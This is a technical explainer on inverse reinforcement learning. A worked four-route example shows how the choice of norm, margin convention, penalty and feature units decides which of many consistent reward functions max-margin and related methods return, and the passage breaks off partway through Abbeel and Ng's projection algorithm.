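# How norms, losses and feature scaling decide which reward inverse reinforcement learning returns

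## Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is pursuing by watching what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores every situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would account for it. Apprenticeship learning, a closely related problem, seeks behaviour that does about as well as a demonstrator's under the demonstrator's unknown reward. The literature calls the demonstrator "the expert", even when the demonstrations are poor.

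*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) motivates the problem with driving. Competent drivers cannot write down how they weigh following distance against speed, lane choice and distance from pedestrians, so engineers adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Demonstrating the behaviour is easier, but a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this degeneracy and suggests picking a reward that separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives as sharply as possible. The reward such a method returns therefore depends partly on the expert and partly on the designer's rule for choosing among the candidates.

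### Rewards, features and discounted totals

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. In IRL, the observer knows all of these except R. A policy π assigns to each state an action, or probabilities over actions. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average.

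Most of these methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of a state. In driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. The reward is then R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features of state s and w is the list of weights. The observer knows φ and tries to infer w. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) points out that the features can be nonlinear functions of the state, which makes the assumption less restrictive than it looks.

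Linearity pays off in one line of algebra:

value(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The second step substitutes the linear reward, and the third moves w outside the average, since w is the same at every time step. The remaining factor, μ(π), is the vector of feature expectations, which gives the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. Two policies with the same μ have the same value whatever the weights are, so μ and the weights are enough to compute a policy's value. If an agent flips a coin at the start and then follows one of two policies throughout, its feature expectations are the average of those of the two policies.

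### Four routes

A walker chooses one of four circular routes and repeats it indefinitely. Each step has two features, shade (feature 1) and quiet (feature 2). The discount factor is 0.75. For simplicity, each route has the same feature values at every step, so its discounted feature totals are the per-step values times 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. The walker is the expert and chooses route E.

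| Route | Features per step | Discounted totals μ | Difference vector d (E minus route) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0, 0.5) | (0, 2) | (3, 1) |
| B | (1, 0.25) | (4, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| C | (0.25, 1) | (1, 4) | (2, −1) |
| E | (0.75, 0.75) | (3, 3) | |

Under weights w, the value of E exceeds that of another route by w·d. That amount is the margin. A reward is consistent with the walker's choice when no margin is negative, which gives three inequalities:

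- against A: 3w1 + w2 ≥ 0
- against B: −w1 + 2w2 ≥ 0, so w2 ≥ w1/2
- against C: 2w1 − w2 ≥ 0, so w2 ≤ 2w1

The inequalities for B and C together put w2 between w1/2 and 2w1. That is only possible if w1 is at least zero, and if w1 is zero then w2 is zero as well, so every consistent reward except the all-zero vector has a positive w1. The inequality for A then holds automatically, so the walker's rejection of A adds no information beyond B and C. Brown and Niekum find the same redundancy in gridworlds, where many of the inequalities do not bind, and they use linear programming to remove the redundant ones. Choosing between routes by coin flip adds no constraints either, because the margin over a mixture is the average of the margins over its parts.

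On a plane with w1 across and w2 up, the consistent weights fill a wedge between the ray through (2, 1) and the ray through (1, 2). The wedge spans about 37 degrees out of 360, so one observed choice has eliminated roughly nine-tenths of the possible directions. Both weights must be positive, which means the walker likes both shade and quiet, but the ratio w1/w2 can still be anywhere from 1/2 to 2, a fourfold range.

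### The cone, its tip and its length

The wedge generalises beyond this example. If two weight vectors both satisfy w·d ≥ 0 for every alternative, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either, which makes the set of such vectors a convex cone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes this cone for rewards that assign a separate number to each state–action pair. The policy's occupancy, the discounted frequency with which it visits each pair, then replaces μ, and the consistent rewards form the normal cone at the expert's occupancy.

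Brown and Niekum, following Ng and Russell, require that in every state the expert's action do at least as well as any other action, if the expert's policy is followed afterwards. This is stricter than comparing whole policies from the start, since it covers states that the expert may never reach. The reward weights that satisfy it still form an intersection of half-spaces through the origin. They illustrate this with a six-cell gridworld of white and grey cells. The full policy implies that both colours have negative weights and that grey is bad enough to justify a detour. A single demonstration from an uninformative starting cell leaves open the possibility that the two colours are equally bad, while one from the top right corner constrains the weights as much as the full policy does.

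At the tip of the cone, w = (0, 0), every route has a value of zero, so E is as good as any other and each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. The zero reward fits this walker, but it would equally fit a walker who took A, so no demonstration can rule it out.

Fixing the scale does not always rule out uninformative rewards. Kim and colleagues restrict rewards to the simplex, the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to one. This excludes the zero reward but still allows one that gives every state and action the same value, which is just as uninformative. They note that a solver may return such a reward, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. This problem does not arise with the four routes, because only w = (0, 0) makes them all equally good.

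An expert who is not optimal under any non-zero weights creates the opposite difficulty. Suppose the walker had flipped a coin between B and C, for average totals of (2.5, 2.5). Doing at least as well as both B and C would require w1 = w2, as well as E would require w1 + w2 ≤ 0, and as well as A would require 2.5w1 + 0.5w2 ≥ 0. Only zero weights satisfy all these conditions, so the cone shrinks to its tip. A method for real demonstrations has to handle this case.

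The length of w doesn't affect which route is best, because doubling w doubles every margin and changes no sign. Neu and Szepesvári (2007) make this point in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*. They add that in any non-trivial problem the solutions differ by more than their scale, so the choice that matters is the direction of w within the cone.

Scaling the inferred reward can change behaviour when someone adds a second reward to it. Under w = (1, 1), E is worth 6 and B is worth 5, so a bonus of 2 for taking B would switch the walker from E to B. Under (10, 10), the values are 60 and 50, and the same bonus would not change the route. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies agents whose unknown reward is added to a known reward that changes with the task. In that setting, two rewards produce the same behaviour in all tasks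 only if they differ by a constant across states. The results below assume that the inferred reward is the whole reward.

### A pair of routes the expert never faced

As long as the choice is among the original four routes, the direction of the weights hardly matters either. A planner picks E for any weights strictly inside the wedge. Brown and Niekum state a version of this as a proposition, that any consistent weights lose nothing in the original task provided the resulting reward is not constant. This is not quite true on the edges of the wedge. At (2, 1), E and B are both worth 9, so a planner could pick B, which would lose 1 point out of 24 if the walker's true weights are (5, 3).

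Now close the four routes and open two new ones, X with totals (4, 0) and Y with totals (0, 5). X is all shade and Y is all quiet. (At the same discount factor, Y needs 1.25 units of quiet per step. Abbeel and Ng keep their features between 0 and 1, which would exclude it, but nothing in the comparison depends on that range.) Here are the values of all six routes under two rewards from inside the wedge:

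| Weights | A | B | C | E | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 3) | 6 | 23 | 17 | 24 | 20 | 15 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Both rewards rank E first among the original four routes, so both explain the walker's behaviour perfectly, but they rank the new routes X and Y in opposite orders. X and Y tie when w2 = 0.8w1, a line that runs through the wedge. Consistent rewards below the line rank X higher, and those above it rank Y higher. If a planner uses (1, 1) on behalf of a walker whose weights are (5, 3), it chooses Y and collects 15 instead of 20. In the reverse case, it chooses X and collects 4 instead of 5.

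Observing more choices among the same four routes may not settle whether the walker favours Y. Suppose the walker's weights are (5, 3) and the observer learns the complete ranking: E, then B, then C, then A. Preferring B to C requires w1 ≥ w2, which narrows the wedge to w2 between w1/2 and w1. The line w2 = 0.8w1 still runs through this wedge. Weights of (1, 0.9) reproduce the complete ranking but favour Y.

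In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves ambiguity that a second could remove, if the second makes possible feature differences outside the span of those in the first. The four routes do not meet that condition, because the feature differences (3, 1) and (−1, 2) already span the plane. Ambiguity remains here because choices among a few routes yield inequalities, not exact exchange rates. A closer parallel is the paper's pair of small gridworlds, which share two features and one true reward but differ in layout. The rewards that fit optimal behaviour in one layout are a strict subset of those that fit optimal behaviour in the other, so somebody who learns only from the less informative layout can end up with a reward that fails in the other.

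The failure also shows up in experiments by Larian and colleagues. They generated 50 gridworlds with a common reward, held out 10, and trained a max-margin learner on feedback from the rest. The learned reward led to no loss on the held-out worlds when they chose environments and queries to cover as many distinct inequalities as possible, but to substantial losses when they spread the same amount of feedback uniformly.

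Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, argue that rewards that explain the same demonstrations may lead to different policies in a new setting, so anyone who has only the original behaviour needs a rule for choosing among them. A different model of the expert can reduce the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume entropy regularisation, under which the agent randomises and takes better actions more often instead of always taking the best one. How often the agent takes each action then gives information about how much better one action is than another, and behaviour under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to a constant. Margin methods don't use such a model, and whether their choice of reward matters in practice is disputed separately.

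### Where the conventions come in

Scaling up the weights increases E's margin over its closest rival indefinitely. The smallest margin is 1 under (1, 1), 2 under (2, 2) and 1,000 under (1000, 1000). A largest margin therefore exists only if the size of w is limited, and the shape of the limit can affect which direction of w achieves it. Abbeel and Ng's theory assumes that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1, but the algorithm in the same paper caps the Euclidean length of w. Kim and colleagues restrict w to the simplex, and none of these limits is derived from the expert's behaviour.

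"Sets E apart" can refer to the margin over the closest rival or to the sum of the margins over all rivals, and these two readings disagree about the test pair. Scaling (1, 1) up to (4, 4) makes it comparable with (5, 3), because both pairs of weights then sum to 8. The margins over A, B and C are 16, 4 and 4 under (4, 4), and 18, 1 and 7 under (5, 3). So (4, 4) has the larger margin over the closest rival, by 4 to 1, but (5, 3) has the larger sum, by 26 to 24. A designer could also require a larger margin over routes that differ more from the demonstration, and would then have to decide how to measure the difference.

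Of the three conventions, units are the easiest to overlook. Suppose a new meter gives quiet readings twice as high on the same streets. All the quiet totals double, so the reward that was (5, 3) becomes (5, 1.5), with all values unchanged. The wedge now requires w2 to lie between w1/4 and w1, which puts the weights (1, 1) on its edge, where E and C tie at 9. The limit on w usually stays the same, because the designer set it for the numerical weights, without reference to the streets. Neu and Szepesvári object to Abbeel and Ng's method because it needs the correct scale of every feature in advance.

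## How L1, L2 and L∞ limits choose a reward

To maximise E's margin over its closest rival, the designer finds the weights w that make the smallest w·d as large as possible, subject to a limit on the size of w. The limit can apply to the L1 norm (the sum of the weights' absolute values), the L2 norm (their Euclidean length, which Abbeel and Ng's algorithm caps) or the L∞ norm (the largest absolute value among them). For the weights (3, 1), these norms are 4, about 3.16 and 3.

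With two weights and a limit of 1, the permitted weights fill a diamond under L1, a disc under L2 and a square under L∞. The diamond's corners lie on the axes, where one weight is zero, and the square's corners lie on the diagonals, where both weights are equally large.

### One rival

If A were the only alternative, the only difference vector would be (3, 1), and the designer would maximise 3w1 + w2. Under L1, a unit of weight adds 3 to the margin if placed on shade and 1 if placed on quiet, so all the weight goes to shade and the answer is (1, 0). Under L2, the best weights point in the same direction as the difference vector, which gives about (0.95, 0.32) after scaling to length 1. Under L∞, each weight has its own limit, so both rise to 1 and the answer is (1, 1).

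These rewards do not all rank the new routes X and Y the same way. X has totals (4, 0) and Y has totals (0, 5). X wins by 4 to 0 under (1, 0) and by 12 to 5 under (3, 1), but Y wins by 5 to 4 under (1, 1). The observer knows only that the walker prefers E to A, so the choice of norm determines how X and Y are ranked.

The L1 and L2 answers also fail on the original routes once B is available, because both rank B above E. Under (1, 0), B is worth 4 and E is worth 3. Under (3, 1), B is worth 13 and E is worth 12. The L∞ answer lies in the wedge of consistent rewards only by luck. With a single rival, an L∞ limit gives each feature a weight of plus or minus 1, depending on the sign of its entry in d. If that rival had been B, the answer would have been (−1, 1), which describes a walker who dislikes shade.

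### The best margin is a distance

With several rivals, we can plot the difference vectors as points and take their convex hull, the region a rubber band stretched around them would enclose. Here the hull is a triangle with corners at (3, 1), (−1, 2) and (2, −1). Each point in it is the difference between E's totals and those of some random mixture of A, B and C. A mixture with exactly E's totals would put the origin in the hull, so the distance from the origin to the hull measures how closely a mixture of the rivals can match E's totals.

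The best achievable margin equals that gap measured in the dual norm. The dual norm of a vector d is the largest value of w·d over all w with norm at most 1. In the single-rival case, where d = (3, 1), the best margin was 3 under L1 (the largest entry), 3.16 under L2 (the length) and 3 + 1 = 4 under L∞. The dual of L1 is therefore L∞, the dual of L∞ is L1, and L2 is its own dual.

The proof is short. A mixture's margin is an average of its parts' margins, so the smallest margin over the hull is the same as the smallest over the original rivals. Then, with w ranging over the permitted weights and d over the hull,

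max over w of (min over d of w·d) = min over d of (max over w of w·d) = min over d of the dual size of d

The first equality follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies because both sets are convex, closed and bounded, and w·d is linear in each argument. The second follows from the definition of the dual norm.

For the walker, the nearest part of the triangle is the edge from B to C, along which the two entries sum to 1.

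| Limit on w | Norm for the distance | Nearest point | Best margin | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | L∞ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| L2 | L2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| L∞ | L1 | anywhere from (1, 0) to (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |

A coin flip between B and C gives the point (0.5, 0.5), which is half a unit short of E on each feature. All three limits now give the direction (1, 1).

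Duality also helps in choosing a norm when measurements are imperfect. If the observer measures a difference vector with an error δ, the margin is off by w·δ, which is at most the dual norm of δ when w has norm 1. The max-margin reward therefore tolerates the largest measurement error before E no longer ranks first. An L1 limit on w suits an observer who thinks every entry could be wrong by up to some amount, and an L∞ limit suits one who thinks the total error across entries is bounded.

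### When the norm stops mattering

At the optimum, B and C both bind, meaning that their margins equal the smallest margin m. That gives two equations:

- −w1 + 2w2 = m
- 2w1 − w2 = m

Their only solution is w = (m, m). The limit on w determines m, and so the length of w, but can't change its direction. The same holds with n features whenever n rivals with linearly independent difference vectors bind. The norm can then affect the reward only by changing which rivals bind.

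Dropping rivals from the list shows when that happens. The table gives directions, with lengths ignored.

| Rivals on the list | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| A and B | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| A and C | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| A, B and C | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

In the third row, A and C both have a margin of 5 under (2, −1), so both bind, and the L2 and L∞ limits return this direction. Scaling it to an L1 size of 1 gives (2/3, −1/3), with both margins equal to 5/3. The corner (1, 0) has margins of 3 over A and 2 over C, so its smaller margin is larger than 5/3. The L1 limit therefore returns (1, 0), where only C binds. In the second row, all three norms agree on (1, 4), yet C beats E by 17 to 15 under that reward. Agreement between the norms shows that the listed rivals leave no freedom in w, but a rival missing from the list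 can still beat E.

When there are more features than rivals, each norm produces a recognisable pattern of weights. If k rivals are binding, the L1 problem always has a solution with at most k non-zero weights, and the L∞ problem always has one with at most k − 1 weights below the limit in magnitude. Both facts follow from counting constraints at a corner of a linear program. With 100 features and five binding rivals, some L1 solution therefore ignores at least 95 features, and some L∞ solution puts at least 96 at full strength. Under L2, the weights are proportional to the nearest point of the hull, which is an average of the binding difference vectors, so they usually involve every feature on which those rivals differ from the expert. Algorithms that add one rival per round start with fewer rivals than features, so the norm has most influence in their early rounds.

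### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with an observer who knows the expert's entire policy and represents the reward as one number per state. The state-by-state test that Brown and Niekum use comes from this paper.

Call the expert's action in every state a1, and let P_a(i) be the row of next-state probabilities after action a in state i. Under the expert's policy, the values of the states satisfy V = R + γP_a1 V, so V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, goes through the next step. Because the reward depends only on the current state, it is the same for every action there and cancels from the comparison. The policy is optimal exactly when a1 leads to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. Substituting for V gives

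(P_a1(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every state i and every action a other than a1

Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), write F_ai for the vector that multiplies R. It corresponds to d for the routes, since it lists how much more often, with discounting, the agent will visit each state if it takes a1 now instead of a. A 5-by-5 grid with four moves has 75 of these inequalities but about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies. If all the inequalities hold strictly, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

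The all-zero reward also satisfies these constraints. Skanda Vaidyanath's review of the paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains that requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one isn't enough, because this excludes the zero reward but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to it. A small distance between two rewards also doesn't mean they lead to similar behaviour. *STARC*, a proposal for measuring how much reward functions differ, points out that a non-constant reward and its negative rank all policies in opposite orders, however small the distance between them.

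Ng and Russell therefore add an objective. Their program chooses R to maximise

Σ over states i of (min over actions a of F_ai·R) − λ‖R‖₁

subject to F_ai·R ≥ 0 throughout and to every entry of R lying between −Rmax and Rmax. The minimum picks out the gap between a1 and the next-best action, and the sum adds up these gaps over states. The objective therefore mixes the two readings of "sets E apart" from the previous section, with the closest rival within a state and a sum across states. A large gap in one state can make up for a gap of zero in another.

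The program also uses two norms at once. An L∞ limit bounds the size of each reward, which keeps the gaps from growing indefinitely. An L1 penalty with strength λ is meant to keep the reward simple. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, this penalty encourages a reward that is non-zero in only a few states.

Vaidyanath's review reports a threshold λ₀. Above it the answer is R = 0, and below it R stays well away from zero. A little algebra shows why. Write G(R) for the sum of the gaps. Doubling R doubles both G(R) and ‖R‖₁, so for any non-zero reward the objective equals

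‖R‖₁ × (G(R)/‖R‖₁ − λ)

If λ is larger than the ratio G(R)/‖R‖₁ for every non-zero consistent reward, all of these rewards score below zero and R = 0 is optimal. If λ is smaller than the ratio for some reward, that reward scores above zero, and scaling it up improves the score until an entry reaches Rmax. The solution therefore jumps from zero to the limit set by Rmax when λ falls below λ₀, the largest ratio of any consistent reward. Just below λ₀, only rewards with nearly the largest gap per unit of L1 norm can score above zero. The review concludes that the best λ is just below λ₀.

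Ng and Russell tried the program on a small gridworld whose true reward is non-zero in a single cell. The plots reproduced in The Gradient show that the recovered reward became simpler as they increased λ. This test favours an L1 penalty because the true reward is about as sparse as possible.

Part of the sparsity an L1 penalty produces depends on an arbitrary choice of where to set zero. Adding the same constant to every state's reward leaves all the inequalities unchanged, because the agent makes the same total discounted number of future visits whatever it does now, so the entries of F_ai sum to zero. In a 25-cell grid, a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere has an L1 size of 1, while a reward of 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere has an L1 size of 24 and the same optimal behaviour. The penalty therefore strongly favours a reward at the goal over a negative reward at each step. The two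 are no longer interchangeable if the episode ends at the goal, because a negative reward at each step then gives the agent a reason to hurry that an undiscounted reward at the goal does not.

### What the penalty does to the walker

The routes are not states, but a close relative of the program works on them. Maximise the sum of E's margins over A, B and C, minus λ times the L1 size of w. Require every margin to be at least zero and each weight to be at most 1 in size. The difference vectors add up to (4, 2), and both weights are positive inside the wedge, so the objective is

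(4 − λ)w1 + (2 − λ)w2

When λ is below 2, both coefficients are positive and both weights go to 1. When λ passes 2, the coefficient on w2, the weight on quiet, becomes negative, so w2 falls to the minimum allowed by the constraint w2 ≥ w1/2. The objective is then (5 − 1.5λ)w1, which increases with w1 as long as λ is below 10/3, so w1 stays at 1. Above 10/3, both weights are zero.

| Penalty λ | Weights | E | B | X | Y |
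| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 2 | (1, 1) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 to 10/3 | (1, 0.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| above 10/3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle band, the expert's route only ties with B, and the ranking of X and Y is reversed. The threshold λ₀ is 10/3, so following the advice to set λ just below it gives weights on this edge of the wedge. A planner using these weights could send the walker along B, which the walker turned down. Ng and Russell's own constraints are also "at least zero" constraints, so they allow ties too.

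(1, 0.5) is not sparse either. The penalty pushes towards (1, 0), the sparsest reward in which the walker still likes shade, but (1, 0) ranks B above E, so the consistency constraint stops the second weight at 0.5. For this walker, the penalty reduces E's margin without making the reward sparse.

### From a known policy to sampled trajectories

A table of rewards is impractical when the number of states is very large or infinite, so Ng and Russell's next version writes the reward as a weighted sum of features and checks the inequalities only at a sample of states. The chosen features may not express any reward that makes the expert optimal. The program therefore allows violations but penalizes them by replacing each gap x with p(x), which equals x when x is at least zero and 2x when x is negative, so violations count double.

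The last version drops the assumption that the observer knows the policy. The observer has trajectories from the expert, can simulate other policies, and can compute an optimal policy for any given reward. Vaidyanath's review sets out the loop:

1. Start with the expert's policy and one random policy.
2. Choose the weights that maximise the sum of p(expert's estimated value − rival's estimated value) over the rivals so far.
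3. Find the best policy for the resulting reward and add it to the list of rivals.
4. Repeat from step 2 until satisfied with the reward.

In the walker example, if each weight must lie between −1 and 1 and the random start is B, step 2 returns the weights (−1, 1). C is the best route under those weights, so it joins the list. The next weights are (1, 1). E is the best route under these, so the search finds no better rival. If the start is C, step 2 first returns (1, −1), B joins the list, and the next weights are again (1, 1). If the start is A, step 2 returns (1, 1) immediately.

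Ng and Russell tried the feature-based method on mountain car, a standard task where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The true reward was −1 per step until the car reached the goal. With 26 evenly spaced Gaussian bumps over the car's position as features, the method recovered the general shape of this reward. The sampled version produced reasonable solutions on a continuous grid, a unit square where each move covers 0.2 plus noise and the true reward is 1 in one corner square and 0 elsewhere. In both tasks the features were smooth bumps over the quantity that determined the true reward, which helped the method a good deal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the sampled algorithm as an important first step, but not very practical or efficient.

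For the routes, the factor of 2 in p makes the weights stop at (1, 0.5) under the L1 penalty from the previous example, as they do under the hard constraint. Without that factor, the weights would jump from (1, 1) to (1, 0) as λ passed 2, and the inferred walker would prefer B.

Doubling negative margins does not always rule out weights that contradict the demonstration, because the sum also depends on how many similar rivals are on the list. Suppose the list holds A, B and six routes with C's totals, and there is no L1 penalty. At (1, −1), the six copies of C contribute 3 each, A contributes 2, and B's margin of −3 counts as −6, for a total of 14. The consistent weights (1, 0.5) and (1, 1) score only 12.5 and 11, so the program returns (1, −1), which describes a walker who dislikes quiet and should have taken B. The smallest margin would be the same with one copy of C or six. In the sampled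 version, the list consists of the policies the loop has generated, so the number of similar rivals depends partly on which policies the search happens to find.

### Sparsity as an aim

Komanduru and Honorio describe Ng and Russell's objective as a choice made to get a unique solution, and propose minimising ‖R‖₁ instead, subject to F_ai·R ≥ 1 for every state and alternative action. This is equivalent to maximising the smallest margin with ‖R‖₁ fixed, because both problems give a reward in the same direction and differ only in its scale. The constraint also rules out ties between the expert's action and any alternative. For the walker, the smallest weights with all margins at least 1 are (1, 1), which favour Y, while the L1-penalised sum gave (1, 0.5), which favours X. Two methods can therefore disagree about the test pair even when both use an L1 norm.

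Komanduru and Honorio sort IRL problems by where the origin lies relative to the hull of the F vectors. If the origin is inside the hull, only the zero reward fits, as with the walker who flips a coin between B and C when E is also available. If the origin is on the boundary, some non-zero reward fits but none makes the expert strictly best. The coin-flipper would be a boundary case if E did not exist, because (1, 1) would be the only direction that fits, and B and C would tie with the coin flip. In a boundary case, the slightest error in estimating the transition probabilities can put the origin on either side of the boundary, and they conclude that solving such a case reliably would take infinitely many samples. Their method is for the third case, where the origin lies outside the hull.

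They give two reasons for using the L1 norm. It favors sparse rewards, which are simple, and it gives a guarantee against estimation error whether or not the true reward is sparse. Let β be the largest margin that a reward with an L1 norm of 1 can achieve, which is 0.5 for the walker. If every entry of the estimated F vectors is within β/2 of its true value, the reward computed from the estimates is also consistent with the true vectors. This is the dual-norm argument again, with errors measured entry by entry and the reward measured in L1. The number of samples needed grows with 1/β² and with the square of the number of states that can follow a given state and action, but only with the logarithm of the product of the number of states and the number of actions. They report that in simulations with 5 states and 5 actions, and with 7 of each, their formulation was more reliable than Ng and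 Russell's program at recovering a reward that makes the specified policy optimal.

The theorem guarantees only that the returned reward is consistent. Suppose the observer estimates the difference vectors as (−0.75, 2.25) for B and (1.75, −1.25) for C, so that each entry is off by 0.25, the largest error the theorem allows. The program then returns (7/6, 5/6). Under these weights E's true margins over B and C are 0.5 and 1.5, so the reward is still consistent. But the estimation error has reversed the order of X and Y, which are now worth 4.67 and 4.17.

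Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, apply an L1 penalty to a reward that their algorithm, RCAL, never represents directly. RCAL learns a score q(s, a) for each action in each state, and its policy takes the action with the highest score. For each demonstrated state, the loss is

max over a of [q(s, a) + l(s, a)] − q(s, expert's action)

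where l(s, a) sets how far ahead of action a the expert's action has to be. Many score functions meet this demand, and the loss by itself takes no account of where actions lead. To bring in the dynamics, Piot and colleagues treat q as the optimal long-run value of each action under some reward. Running the standard equation for such values backwards recovers that reward:

R_q(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ × (average over next states s′ of the best score in s′)

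Ideally, RCAL would penalise the L1 norm of R_q, the reward implied by the scores q. Because the transition probabilities are unknown, it instead penalises the average of |q(s, a) − γ × best score in s′| over sampled transitions. With the penalty weight λ at zero, RCAL is an ordinary classifier of actions, and as λ rises it favours scores whose implied reward is small.

This substitute is stricter than an L1 penalty on the reward. Suppose γ is 0.9, q(s, a) is 0, and the action leads with equal probability to a state whose best score is 10 or to one whose best score is −10. The implied reward is 0, but each sampled transition contributes 9 to the penalty. Piot and colleagues show that, with enough data, a small penalty guarantees a small L1 size for the implied reward, but this example shows that a small L1 size doesn't guarantee a small penalty. In a noisy environment, the penalty also discourages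 scores that differ widely among the possible next states, even where the reward is zero. The combined criterion isn't convex either, and Piot and colleagues say that their boosting procedure, which builds q from small decision trees, isn't guaranteed to reach the global minimum. The reward that RCAL implies can therefore depend on the search as well as on the norm.

Their case for sparsity draws on earlier comparisons, which found that plain classification of actions works well when the reward is informative at most steps, and that IRL does better when the reward is sparse. They infer that the problems in which the order of events matters are the ones with sparse rewards, and design the penalty for those. This assumption is plausible for reaching a goal or avoiding a crash, but it fits the walker poorly, because he collects shade and quiet at every step.

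### Penalties as prior beliefs

Bayesian IRL represents any expectation of a sparse reward as part of the prior, which is what the observer believed before seeing any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir combine prior knowledge with the evidence of the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. Up to a constant, the logarithm of that distribution is the log-likelihood of the behaviour plus the log of the prior. A Laplace prior on each weight, with density proportional to exp(−|w|/b), contributes −‖w‖₁/b, which is an L1 penalty. A Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ contributes −‖w‖₂²/(2σ²), a penalty on the squared L2 norm. A uniform prior over a box adds no penalty inside the box and excludes everything outside it, as an L∞ limit does.

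Suppose the walker chooses between E and A with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their values. The probability of E is then 1/(1 + exp(−(3w1 + w2))). After one choice of E, the most probable weights are about (0.23, 0) under a Laplace prior with b = 1 and (1, 1) under a uniform prior on the square. Under a Gaussian prior of any width, they point along (3, 1). These are the directions that the L1, L∞ and L2 limits, respectively, gave against A alone. The threshold also reappears, because a Laplace prior with b below 2/3 is so concentrated around zero that one choice can't move the most probable weights away from it. With several rivals, the directions match less closely because the likelihood depends on all of them. As the prior widens, the weights grow and the closest rival comes to dominate the likelihood, so the direction approaches the max-margin answer for the corresponding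 norm.

The Bayesian reading gives a reason to question the L1 convention, which corresponds to a Laplace prior on the weights. A weight drawn from a Laplace distribution is almost never exactly zero, so someone who held this prior wouldn't believe that most features were irrelevant. The zeros come from reporting only the most probable reward.

Keeping the whole distribution also removes most of the disagreement between norms. Suppose the walker always takes the best route. Observing E among the four then rules out everything outside the wedge and leaves the prior's proportions inside it unchanged. The probability that the walker prefers X to Y is 33% under a Laplace prior, 33% under a Gaussian prior and 30% under a uniform prior on the square. The walker's preference in the test pair remains uncertain under all three, which seems a fairer account of what the observer has learned than any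 of the single rewards above.

A planner may still need a single reward. *On the Partial Identifiability in ReL* (2025; ReL is reward learning) argues for choosing one based on its intended use. According to the paper, one existing approach needs extra feedback, which is often unavailable, and another rules out uses such as transferring a learned reward to a new environment. The reward chosen by the paper's method can be inconsistent with the demonstrations, as long as it performs better in the intended application than any other reward.

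For the test pair, one way to follow this advice is to compare the worst losses. If the weights have an L1 norm of 1, a planner that picks Y loses at most 1, which happens when the walker's weights are (2/3, 1/3). A planner that picks X can lose 2, which happens when they are (1/3, 2/3). Measuring the weights in L2 or L∞ changes both losses, but X's worst loss is still twice Y's, so Y is the safer choice under all three norms.

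## Abbeel and Ng's max-margin and projection algorithms

Ng and Russell's last program built its list of rival policies by finding the best policy under each new guess of the reward. Abbeel and Ng keep that loop in both of their 2004 algorithms but use it to find a policy that does about as well as the expert. A policy with the expert's feature expectations does exactly as well as the expert under any reward weights, so the search can stop once it can reproduce those expectations. The rewards it tries along the way are a means of finding useful policies.

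### The two loops

The max-margin version has five steps:

1. Pick any policy, compute its feature expectations and put them on a list.
2. Find the weights w, of Euclidean length at most 1, that make the expert's smallest margin over the listed policies as large as possible. Call that margin t.
3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy under the reward w·φ(s).
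5. Add that policy's feature expectations to the list and return to step 2.

The L2 limit makes step 2 a quadratic program. Abbeel and Ng point out that this is the same problem as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only the expert and the other contains the policies found so far.

The projection version needs no quadratic programming. It keeps a single running point m, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations. When step 4 produces a new policy with feature expectations μ_new, the algorithm moves m along the straight line towards μ_new and stops at the point nearest the expert:

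m ← m + α(μ_new − m), where α = (μ_new − m)·(μE − m) / ‖μ_new − m‖²

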